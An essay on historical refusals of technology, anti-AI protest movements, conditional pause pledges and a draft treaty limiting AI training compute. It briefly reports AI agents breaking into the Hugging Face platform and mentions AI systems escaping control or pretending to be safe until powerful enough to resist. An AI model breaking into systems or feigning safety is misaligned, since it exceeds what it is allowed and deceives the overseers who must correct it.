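Italy shut its last nuclear power plants by 1990 and kept its hospitals, computers and car factories. Several other societies have also refused a single technology for decades, which shouldn't be possible if modern technology is as indivisible as Kaczynski claimed. If people could refuse dangerous AI in the same way, they wouldn't need to consider anything as terrible as the collapse of industry. But most of the lasting refusals involved technologies with good substitutes and little military value, and most applied in only one country.

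### Joy's proposal and Kurzweil's reply

Bill Joy wanted people to relinquish the most dangerous work in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (manipulating matter at the scale of atoms) by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons. He argued that these weapons would take enormous effort to create but others could then copy them easily, so the United States was safer not creating them. The same reasoning applies to AI models, which are very expensive to train but can be copied for very little.

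Joy expected enforcement to be hard because companies, not government laboratories, were developing these technologies. Inspectors would need to see trade secrets, and scientists would need the courage to report their employers.

Kurzweil replied that the question was how much to relinquish. He quoted Kaczynski's paragraph on indivisibility and agreed that technology's benefits and risks are deeply entangled, but he judged the balance between them very differently. He argued that nobody could cancel nanotechnology because many industries were making things smaller for their own reasons. Banning the whole field, he said, would drive research underground and leave the expertise to less responsible people, such as terrorists.

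Kurzweil did support what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. For example, nanotechnologists could agree not to build devices that can copy themselves in the natural environment. This proposal is hard to reconcile with his praise for the paragraph in which Kaczynski rules out even narrow limits.

His warning about underground research is strongest for technologies that a small group can develop cheaply. A few people can hide a biology laboratory, but they would struggle to hide a large data center.

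In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, the philosopher Max More called Joy's plan a "utopian fantasy" and feared that enforcing it would be worse. He pointed out that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect than most technologies. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although many others, including Germany and Japan, could build them. Governments have been much better at limiting the spread of these weapons than at persuading the countries that already had them to give them up.

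### Would researchers get there anyway?

Bostrom (2009) raises a broader objection to relinquishment in *The Future of Humanity*. His technological completion conjecture is that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If governments stop funding one line of research, others may reach the same capability by an indirect route, or general advances may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

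Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even while continuing other research. Permanent relinquishment depends on the second possibility. Kaczynski's plan depends on ending technological development altogether, in which case the conjecture would not apply.

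The conjecture sets no deadline, so a ban that held for 200 years and then failed would be consistent with it. Two centuries might be long enough to learn how to make AI safe. Without a deadline, no historical case can refute the conjecture, because its defenders can always say that people will develop the technology later.

Bostrom also notes that people may obtain a capability and never use it. German engineers know how to build nuclear reactors, but Germany doesn't run any. This distinction is less reassuring for AI, because a system that escaped human control during testing could cause harm before anyone had decided to use it.

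### Machine-breaking in England

Between 1811 and 1816, the Luddites smashed knitting frames in Nottinghamshire, cloth-finishing machines in Yorkshire and power looms in Lancashire. They didn't oppose all machinery. Nottinghamshire knitters often spared the frames of employers who paid the customary rates, and some won temporary pay rises. But Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected districts, and in January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York. According to figures cloth workers compiled at the time, the number of mechanical shears in Yorkshire rose from about 100 in 1806 to more than 1,400 in 1817. Manufacturers who gave up the machines would have lost business to competitors who kept them under state protection.

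Farm workers seem to have had more success in the "Captain Swing" riots, which began in 1830 and took their name from the signature on threatening letters. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) describes more than 3,000 riots across 45 counties. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. Threshing grain by hand had provided up to half of a laborer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine let one worker do the job of five. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of parishes with threshing machines and 13.6 percent of those without. The army suppressed the unrest, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the government didn't carry out.

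*Rage Against the Machines* (Voth and Caprettini, 2017), an earlier version of the 2019 study, also estimates how many machines parishes adopted after the riots. It uses newspaper advertisements to count threshing and mowing machines between 1832 and 1853. A parish at an average distance from the riots adopted 42 percent more of these machines than an affected parish did, which means the affected parish adopted about 30 percent fewer (1 − 1/1.42).

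This is the best measurement of how machine-breaking affected the spread of a technology, but it relies on advertisements, and a farmer who feared arson might have kept a machine without advertising it. Advertisements also miss most machines. Before the riots, they mentioned threshing machines in only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters later attacked them. The main text of the 2020 version leaves out the result on later adoption. Still, the historian Eric Hobsbawm concluded in 1952 that threshing machines didn't return on anything like their former scale.

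A farmer could go back to hand threshing at little cost because labor was cheap in winter, which probably explains why the riots affected farmers more than the Luddites affected mill owners. The effect didn't last, and steam-powered threshing became standard later in the century. The riots also had little effect on the places where most new machines came from. In the decade after the riots, affected parishes had about a quarter fewer inventors with patents than parishes at an average distance, but that comparison leaves out parishes near manufacturing centers, where inventors registered 75 percent of the patents.

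### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin argued that Japan had voluntarily abandoned an advanced weapon. Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. The Tokugawa government, which took power in the early 1600s, restricted gun-making and ordered fewer guns. Perrin thought warriors returned to the sword partly because they prized it, and partly because a gun let an untrained peasant kill a skilled swordsman.

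Historians object that Japan never gave up guns. Lords kept them in their armories, and the historian David Howell has shown that farmers used them to hunt and to scare animals away from crops. The government controlled who could own guns. It had little reason to improve them because Japan had no major war for over two centuries after a rebellion in 1637 and 1638.

The restrictions lasted because one government dominated the country and no foreign power attacked it. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few years the shogun's government and rival lords were competing to buy and make modern guns. Japan is a good example of a state that neglected a weapon for a long time while it had no serious rival, then quickly returned to it when one appeared.

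### Nuclear power and modified crops

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, has looked for better precedents. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology, but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. The group's case study *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), by Jeffrey Heninger, applies this idea to nuclear power.

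France gets about 70 percent of its electricity from nuclear plants. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and 94 percent of voters rejected a plan for new reactors in 2011, after the accident at Fukushima. Germany also decided to phase out nuclear power after Fukushima and closed its last plants in April 2023. The United States never banned nuclear power, but its regulators kept adding safety rules. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, and companies then almost stopped building reactors.

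These countries gave up a lot. Heninger cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's nuclear plants added $1.6 billion a year to operating costs and caused 1,100 more deaths a year from air pollution, while the benefit of avoiding nuclear waste and the risk of accidents was worth about $0.2 billion a year. For the United States, he puts the direct loss at $16 billion a year, assuming that nuclear plants could replace coal for a fifth of the country's electricity and save $20 per megawatt-hour. That saving depends on American companies being able to build reactors far more cheaply under different rules. He finds almost no direct saving compared with natural gas.

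AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* suggests why regulators could impose such costs. People blame a regulator for approving something that goes wrong, but rarely for blocking something useful. The review also gives the main reason for caution about these cases, which is that companies couldn't collect most of what a reactor was worth to society, because cleaner air benefits everyone a little. Companies may therefore have been much less tempted to build reactors than the totals suggest.

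Some of these refusals are now weakening. Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out law in 2025, and technology firms are backing a nuclear revival in the United States to power data centers. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) describes this revival and warns that public opposition could still obstruct it if host communities carry the risks and get little of the economic benefit.

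AI Impacts also lists genetically modified crops, which most European countries refuse to grow. The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004, when consumers were hostile and supermarkets were removing modified ingredients from their products. The World Trade Organization ruled against the delay in 2006, but European farmers still grow only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. Since 2015, national governments can opt out of growing approved crops, and more than half have done so.

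European farmers could keep using conventional seed, so they lost little by refusing genetically modified crops. Europe also imports large amounts of modified soybeans from the Americas for animal feed, so it refused to grow modified crops but not to use them. In December 2025, European negotiators provisionally agreed to loosen the rules for many gene-edited plants.

### Cloning and weapons

After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned the cloning of human babies. The United States has no federal ban, but nobody has produced a confirmed human clone anywhere. A physical barrier is probably not the reason, since scientists in China cloned monkeys in 2018. But the technique was dangerous, because Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts. People who want children also have alternatives such as fertility treatment and adoption, so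 a doctor who cloned a baby would risk prison or disgrace for very few customers.

A single scientist can still break such a norm. In 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese researcher, announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. His punishment may have deterred others, but it came after the girls were born. Punishment would come too late for a technology that could cause a catastrophe on its first use.

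The renunciation of biological weapons, Joy's model for relinquishment, has a worse record than he suggested. President Richard Nixon renounced the weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned countries from developing, making or stockpiling them. The Soviet Union signed the convention but secretly expanded its program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

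The convention had no inspections, so a government that wanted to cheat had little reason to expect to be caught. The United States could sustain its renunciation more easily because it already had nuclear weapons and didn't need biological ones to deter an attack. Most countries appear to have complied, which is an achievement, but one powerful country was able to ignore the ban for about two decades.

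Nuclear weapons had no such substitute. In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb three years later.

### What made refusals last

The ratings below are rough judgments, and the last row places frontier AI beside the historical cases.

| Technology | Commercial value | Military value | Capable actors | Ease of detection | Substitutes | Outcome |
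|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textile machines | High | Low | Hundreds of manufacturers | Easy | Costlier handwork | Refusal failed within years |
| Threshing machines | Modest | None | Thousands of farmers | Easy | Cheap winter labor | Slower local adoption for about 20 years |
| Guns in Japan | Low | Low in peacetime, high in war | One dominant government and many lords | Moderate | Swords and bows | Tight control for over 200 years |
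| Nuclear power | High, but widely shared | Some, through links to weapons | Dozens of countries | Easy | Coal, gas, wind and solar | Refusal for decades in some countries |
| Modified crops in Europe | Moderate | None | Many farmers and seed companies | Easy with a test | Conventional seed and imports | Little cultivation since the 1990s |
| Human cloning | Low | None | Perhaps dozens of laboratories | Hard before birth | Fertility treatment and adoption | No confirmed case |
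| Biological weapons | None | Uncertain | Dozens of countries | Hard | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Wide compliance, one huge violation |
| Nuclear weapons | None | Very high | Dozens of countries | Fairly easy | None for deterrence | Limited spread, no relinquishment by the leading powers |
| Frontier AI | Very high | High | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Fairly easy for large training runs | Weaker AI and human labor | Undecided |

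Every refusal that lasted left people with a tolerable substitute. Commercial value mattered less than whether anyone who held back would lose to a rival who didn't. Germany and Italy, for example, held back even though it cost them billions of dollars a year. Ease of detection didn't decide the outcome by itself. Laboratories could hide an attempt at human cloning, but few people have wanted to try.

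Detecting violations is crucial when people can gain by breaking a ban. Under a 1987 treaty, governments phased out nearly all production of CFCs, refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer, and manufacturers switched to other chemicals. In the 2010s, scientists monitoring the air noticed new emissions of one CFC and traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell within a few years of the discovery. Nobody had a comparable way to detect the Soviet anthrax program.

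In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger argues that regulators can prevent innovation much more easily than they can stop an existing technology from spreading, because by then the designs exist and the benefits are clear. Scientists are especially influential early on. For example, AI Impacts estimates that cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring benefits roughly a thousand times as large by mid-century, yet opposition from climate scientists and activists has held back even research. But such a taboo can weaken quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke this one, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

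These cases can't show how often refusal works, because people easily forget a technology that nobody built. Suppose half of 100 attempts at refusal succeed, and historians remember 90 percent of the failures but only 30 percent of the successes. They would remember 45 failures and 15 successes and conclude that refusal works a quarter of the time.

Other biases make refusal look more successful than it is. AI Impacts deliberately searched for cases of restraint. Few people may have wanted some of the technologies on its list, such as nuclear explosions for construction work. Secret violations can also be mistaken for compliance, as the Soviet program was for years.

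### Where frontier AI fits

Frontier AI would be harder to refuse than nuclear power because developers can keep more of the value it creates. A reader of *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* objected that a company can train and deploy an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, whereas the gains from nuclear power come slowly. AI Impacts expects AI's value to be easier to capture than nuclear power's, and cites Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI as a sign that companies believe they can profit. Governments also expect military advantages from AI, and the United States and China each have reason to fear falling behind.

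Restraint is easier with AI because the supply of advanced chips is concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. Far fewer organizations can train a frontier model than could build a threshing machine or clone a sheep. But inspectors who find a large data center still have to learn what it is doing, and AI Impacts warns that training a dangerous model may look much like updating a search engine. If better software lets developers train dangerous systems with fewer chips, detection will become harder.

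People could also use today's AI, or systems built for narrow tasks such as medical imaging, instead of more capable general systems. That would satisfy many hospitals and offices, but not a company that wants to automate all work or an army that expects its enemy to have something better. Since systems much more capable than today's don't yet exist, governments would still be preventing an innovation, which Heninger considers the easier task. Once someone has built such a system and released it for download, governments would have to stop copies from spreading.

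A national refusal of AI would also protect people less than a national refusal of nuclear power. Italy has no reactors that could melt down, though France has dozens. But a country that refused frontier AI would still be exposed to a system that escaped control elsewhere, so refusal has to cover every country able to build such a system. Human cloning, which hardly anyone wanted, is the only case in the table with no known violation anywhere.

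Frontier AI most resembles nuclear weapons, because both have great military value, few capable builders and large facilities that outsiders can find. Governments have kept most countries from getting nuclear weapons for decades, which is encouraging for efforts to control the spread of AI, but the leading powers kept their own arsenals. That approach would not be enough for AI, because the companies and countries in the lead are the most likely to build a system that nobody can control.

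## Can protest and labor win limits on AI?

The companies most likely to build an AI system that nobody can control have strong reasons to keep going, so someone has to force them to stop or make stopping safe for them. Protesters try to persuade politicians that limits would win votes, and to embarrass companies that claim to be careful. The companies' researchers could go further and withhold their work. By December 2026 these efforts had won attention, conditional promises and some powerful allies, but no law that forbids training a more capable model.

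### The protest groups

Joep Meindertsma, a software engineer, put his job on hold to start PauseAI, the oldest of the main groups, in Utrecht in May 2023. It calls for an international pause on frontier AI training until developers can show that it is safe, and it uses only lawful protest and lobbying. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, PauseAI had no documented policy successes as of April 2026.

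Two activists who met through PauseAI helped found Stop AI because they wanted to use civil disobedience, which PauseAI doesn't allow. Stop AI seeks a permanent international ban on AI that matches or surpasses people at most cognitive tasks. Morgan (2026) describes members blocking the entrances of office buildings and chaining doors shut. They hoped to put the extinction risk before a jury at their own trial. In November 2025, an investigator for their public defender walked on stage during a talk to serve Sam Altman with a subpoena. The group has also argued over its message. Its new leader, Matthew Hall, stopped focusing only on extinction because he thought people who get too scared shut down.

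Pull the Plug, a British group, wants the government to fund citizens' assemblies in which ordinary people, advised by experts, would make binding decisions about AI. Despite the group's name, its organizers write in *About Us* that they aren't against technology or AI. The Guardian reported in early October 2026 that the group had about 300 members and an anonymous backer who works in the AI industry. Members had just interrupted a London industry dinner with a banner and shouts of "Pull the plug on Nvidia".

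Stop the AI Race, led by the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, organizes marches in San Francisco. It drew nearly 200 people in March 2026 and about 400 on July 11, according to Financial Express (2026).

| Group | Demand | Tactics | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | International pause on frontier training until it is safe | Lawful protest and lobbying | Groups in 17 countries |
| Stop AI | Permanent ban on AI that matches or surpasses people | Civil disobedience | Unclear |
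| Pull the Plug | Binding citizens' assemblies | Direct action | About 300 members |
| Stop the AI Race | Each lab promises to pause if all the others do | Marches | About 400 at its July march |

The groups with the most disruptive tactics don't always have the most radical demands. Pull the Plug's members break up dinners to ask for a public deliberation, while PauseAI, which hands out leaflets, wants a worldwide halt to training frontier models.

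Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI Global, told the Guardian that disruptive direct action is "extremely counterproductive" because AI companies could use it to portray the whole movement as criminal. Research on the radical flank effect only partly supports him, since PauseAI might benefit from the presence of a more disruptive group, as Friends of the Earth may have benefited from Just Stop Oil. But that depends on the public telling the two groups apart, and PauseAI and Pull the Plug organized a London march together in February 2026. People who engage in civil disobedience also risk jail. In August, Wynd Kaufmyn, who had blocked the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters, became what the Guardian believes is the first anti-AI protester jailed for direct action.

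### Hunger strikes and marches

On September 1, 2025, Guido Reichstadter, one of Stop AI's founders, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He took only vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. Trazzi began a shorter strike outside Google DeepMind's London office a few days later. Waite (2025) interviewed the London strikers for the magazine Dazed in *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’*, and several other outlets covered the protests. Neither company responded.

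A hunger strike is most likely to work when the strikers demand something the target could realistically concede. Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop its work immediately, which would have meant giving up its business while its competitors carried on. Trazzi later settled on a demand that would require a company to give up much less.

Elliot Callender, 22, began a new hunger strike outside Anthropic on November 23, 2026, and asked for even more than Reichstadter had. Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI*, reports that Callender wants Anthropic to stop training AI, spend at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty, and put a warning on its products titled "AI might kill everyone". The strike was in its tenth day on December 2. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, sees a gap between the urgency of AI safety advocates and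 their openness to drastic measures. Advocates can sincerely fear extinction and still have reason to avoid a sacrifice that probably won't change anything.

News about AI has brought in more people than the hunger strikes did. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week. They reached 681 the week Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Only two people attended the British campaign's first protest, in 2023. Foot (2026) reports in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* that tens of thousands have since signed up to the campaign, presumably as supporters rather than volunteers.

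Attendance at marches has grown more slowly. The February march in London had about 300 people at its peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. PauseAI UK marched through London again in November, and Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports a crowd in the hundreds. That crowd may have been larger than February's, but most of the people who signed up in September clearly did not attend. Both crowds were far smaller than those in the nonviolent campaigns against governments that Chenoweth and Stephan studied.

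Demonstrators also gathered outside Anthropic on November 19, the day its shares began trading, and called for a ban on AI that builds its own successors. Investors valued the company at about $1.27 trillion by the end of the day. Coxon spoke to the crowd and told AFP that AI had become a political problem, not a technical one, and that only political action would slow the companies. In AFP's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026), he advises ordinary users to keep using chatbots, which he considers useful, so he evidently doesn't expect boycotts to help.

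### A promise to stop if everyone else stops

Stop the AI Race has a single demand, that the head of every major AI lab publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same. Sloan (2026) explains in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that he joined the march because companies could meet this demand, and that he would have skipped a march against AI in general.

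The demand addresses the penalty a lab faces if it stops alone. Suppose two labs, A and B, would each rather both pause than both race, but would most like to keep racing while the other pauses. The table scores each outcome from 0 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's score first. A lab that "makes the pledge" will pause only if the other does too.

| What lab A does | Lab B races whatever happens | Lab B makes the pledge and keeps it |
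|---|---|---|
| Races openly | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Stops unconditionally | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Makes the pledge and keeps it | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Makes the pledge and secretly races | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |

If B races, stopping unconditionally gives A the worst score, because B gets the whole lead. The pledge removes this penalty because A doesn't stop until B does. If B has also made the pledge, both labs stop and both do better. An honest pledge is therefore never worse for A than racing openly, and it may be much better.

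But A does best of all by making the pledge and secretly racing. If B suspects this, B won't pause, and both labs are back where they started. Verification changes the calculation. Let *d* be the chance that someone catches A before its cheating pays off, in which case both labs go back to racing and score 1:

expected score from cheating = *d* × 1 + (1 − *d*) × 4 = 4 − 3*d*

Cheating is worse than an honest score of 3 if *d*, the chance of getting caught, is more than one-third. A bigger prize requires better checks. If being the only lab still going were worth 10 instead of 4, the chance of getting caught would have to be more than about 78 percent. A lab that thought its own secret project might kill everyone would be less tempted to cheat, but its rivals couldn't be sure it thought that.

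Some companies have come close to making the pledge. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about a collective pause, and he answered "I think so." Sloan quotes the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, which expects that the company would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did too. However, the institute makes this depend on systems for checking compliance that don't exist yet. A company can say this without giving up much, because its training runs can continue until someone builds those systems.

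The demand also requires every lab to agree. If six labs decided independently and each had a 90 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all six would agree is only 53 percent. One holdout would release the others from their promises. Anthropic's version is easier to satisfy because it covers only developers at or near the frontier, but a lab that starts well behind could catch up during a long pause.

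None of this would work on a company that prefers to race even when everyone else is willing to stop. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. If he means it, only a government could make Meta pause.

### What AI researchers can withhold

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the U.S. government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch and more than 1,200 by July 30. That day, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described growing agreement within the industry that no lab could realistically slow down alone. According to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier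 Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Anthropic endorsed the letter, and its chief executive signed it. Fortune (2026) connects the letter to alarm over the Hugging Face attack.

The Next Web reports three objections from critics. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down. The signatories largely accept this point, and they want an international framework because they expect nobody to slow down alone. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, suspected bad faith because the executives who signed could just stop. They can answer him with the payoff table, though they could still do more by themselves, such as letting inspectors in before anyone requires it. Others saw an attempt by large companies to keep out competitors. This is a reasonable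 worry about expensive licensing rules, but a cap on the largest training runs would hit the biggest companies first.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race* proposes a conditional pledge for workers, a much stronger step than signing a letter, which requires little of an employee. Researchers would promise to stop advancing AI models for at least *K* months once at least *N* employees at every frontier lab had signed the same promise, so nobody would have to stop alone.

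Such a stoppage could have far more leverage than a boycott because experienced researchers are much harder to replace than subscribers. If 200 of the 1,000 researchers at a single lab stop work for three months, the lab loses 600 researcher-months, but its competitors carry on and may hire some of the strikers. If a fifth of researchers stop at every lab, no rival gets ahead and few idle specialists are available to hire, so others should make up much less of the lost work. Unlike resigning, striking also lets worried researchers keep their jobs and influence the company when they return.

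Employees of technology companies have used this power before. In 2018 about 4,000 Google workers signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse, but other contractors took over the work, and in 2025 Google dropped a promise from that period not to develop AI for weapons. In 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, which helped force the board to reinstate Altman. This shows that staff can overrule a board, but in that case they did it to protect the company.

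They also have a lot to lose. Anthropic's stock market debut made most of Coxon's former colleagues multimillionaires, according to AFP. Some may now feel free to leave, while others will want to protect the value of their shares. Employees' leverage may shrink as AI takes over more of their work, so those who want to strike have a reason to organize soon.

By September some were arguing openly. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes a debate inside OpenAI about how far and how fast the race could safely go. But OpenAI's pauses that summer were management decisions, and no strike had taken place.

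### Accidents or job losses

A few months of delay won't be enough if making AI safe takes decades. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne consider how accidents could lead to a lasting ban on dangerous AI research, which they call a cultural plateau. People are unlikely to support a ban until they have seen AI do harm, so safety work that prevents small accidents could make a ban less likely and extinction more likely. They argue that it might be better to let accidents happen and use them as warning shots.

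In reply, Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, doubt that it is permissible to raise the chance of serious harm for the sake of a ban that might never come and might not be necessary. They also doubt that the strategy would work. If an accident killed a few people, companies could call it a glitch and promise to fix it, while a much larger accident might come too late. There might also be no accidents to use, because a dangerous system could pretend to be safe until it was powerful enough to stop.

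Their alternative is to use the anger that rapid automation would cause. Workers who lost their jobs to AI, or expected to, could press governments for a worldwide ban on frontier research. Labor unions already have members and experience, and small businesses that feared ruin might join them. Mass unemployment would also be harder to dismiss as a glitch. But the job losses would have to come quickly. If they were gradual, some workers would find new jobs, governments would placate the rest with small concessions, and many would blame themselves for failing to keep up.

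Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that, in the short run, campaigners might support faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income. They admit that this is ethically dubious but consider it better than allowing accidents, because societies usually let firms replace workers with machines if the firms follow fair procedures. But people accept automation partly because they expect it to benefit almost everyone eventually. Campaigners who supported it in order to cause suffering, and opposed help for the victims, couldn't use that justification.

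The plan also has practical faults, several of which Sterri and Skjelbred raise themselves:

- Unemployment could bring authoritarians to power, who would be less likely to cooperate on a ban.
- Skilled people without work might be more willing to misuse AI.
- AI could become dangerous before it had replaced many workers.
- Unions wouldn't trust campaigners who had helped to destroy their members' jobs.

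They reply to the third of these that investors will pay for more capable models only if earlier ones make money, so widespread automation should come first. But investors already fund AI companies based on revenue they expect years from now. To keep unions' trust, campaigners would have to split into one group that sped up automation and another that organized its victims, without the public finding out. That would be hard to keep secret, especially now that a journal has published the idea.

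Events in 2026 suggest that warning shots are possible. The Hugging Face attack happened well before any catastrophe, and within weeks it helped bring about the employees' letter and a pause at OpenAI. Nobody had to neglect safety to get this warning, so campaigners can use accidents without allowing them to happen. But the warning didn't lead to a ban. The Guardian reports that President Trump wanted AI companies to "self-police", and people disagreed about what the attack meant. PauseAI gained far more volunteers when Coxon explained the danger than when the attack became news, although his explanation might have had less effect if the attack hadn't come first.

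The labor route has less evidence behind it so far. Financial Express cites a count of more than 120,000 layoffs at 228 technology companies by mid-July, but companies cut jobs for many reasons, and no international workers' movement against frontier AI has formed. Where unions have won limits, these have mostly concerned their own workplaces. After a 148-day strike in 2023, American screenwriters got a contract under which studios can't make them use AI and can't treat its output as a writer's work. The contract protects screenwriters but doesn't limit what AI companies train. Sterri and Skjelbred themselves warn that a ban on deploying AI would still allow research, so models could become much more powerful before anyone released them.

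### What the public wants

Far more people support limits on AI in polls than march for them. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. That October, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits, published a survey in which 64 percent said superhuman AI shouldn't be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. Longterm Wiki reports secondhand that about 70 percent of Americans support pausing AI development, but support depends heavily on how pollsters describe the pause.

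These answers are consistent enough to show that limits wouldn't be unpopular, but not how much people would give up for them. A respondent can agree to slower development without considering higher prices, a weaker stock market or a Chinese lead in AI. They can also care more about taxes and vote for a candidate who opposes limits.

The coalition's breadth helps it win votes. Campaigners told the Guardian that students join because they fear for their careers, while older conservationists oppose data centers. The supporter list of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a charity known for defending green belt land, grew from 400 to 4,000. Others object to military AI, and Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes the politics of one such protest as "half-formed". For Pull The Plug's march on December 5, its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* offered places in climate,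 anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student blocs. Frieda Lurken, a founder of the group, told Transformer that people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction would have to unite to have an impact.

Union members, residents and people who fear extinction can all agree to slow AI down, but different laws would satisfy them. A job guarantee would satisfy many union members, and water rules would satisfy many residents, but neither would limit the next training run. A pause on frontier training would do more for people who fear extinction, but companies could keep replacing workers with the models they already have. Sloan cites a point often made by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, that businesses and researchers could spend decades absorbing today's AI even if development stopped now.

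Each part of the coalition can therefore get some of what it wants by making a separate deal, and a company or government that wants to avoid limits on training has good reason to offer one. PauseAI tries to hold the coalition together by arguing that the companies taking people's jobs are trying to build systems that surpass humans at everything, and that nobody knows how to control such systems. That gives workers a reason to support a pause, but a pause won't help someone who has already lost a job to a chatbot. A campaign that also demanded protection from existing AI would give that person a stronger reason to stay in the coalition.

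## What can restrain AI without giving up technology?

Governments could forbid the largest AI training runs while leaving hospitals, phones and today's chatbots alone. Such a halt, if worldwide, would do more to restrain AI than anything else short of collapse, but no government has agreed to one. Companies and individual governments can also slow AI on their own, as some did in 2026, though the delays so far have been short. Meanwhile, researchers can try to prepare protections before the dangers arrive.

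### A treaty to halt frontier training

One of the most detailed plans for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country. The treaty would last until researchers knew how to build safe superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks), which could take decades.

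The treaty would limit the number of computing operations that a developer may use to train a model:

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

These limits are strict. California's definition of a frontier model starts at 10^26 operations, 100 times the level at which the treaty would forbid training. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the treaty's limit. People could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody can predict a model's capabilities before training it.

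To enforce the limits, governments would first have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, and move it to a declared site if it wasn't already at one. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. Owners could keep their chips but would have to give 14 days' notice before moving them. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory.

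Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. A developer planning a medium-sized training run would have to show them its code and training data beforehand and use only approved methods. Governments could also interview researchers, reward whistleblowers and demand inspections of suspicious sites.

A country that broke the rules or refused to join would face a ban on buying AI chips, followed by economic sanctions. If those failed, coalition members could take stronger action to disrupt its project. Chips would be gathered at declared sites partly so that other countries could disable them more easily. The treaty therefore ultimately depends on states threatening force.

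If every capable country complied with the treaty, almost nobody could replace the training it stopped. A partial halt would achieve much less. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries without global enforcement would probably gain a couple of years.

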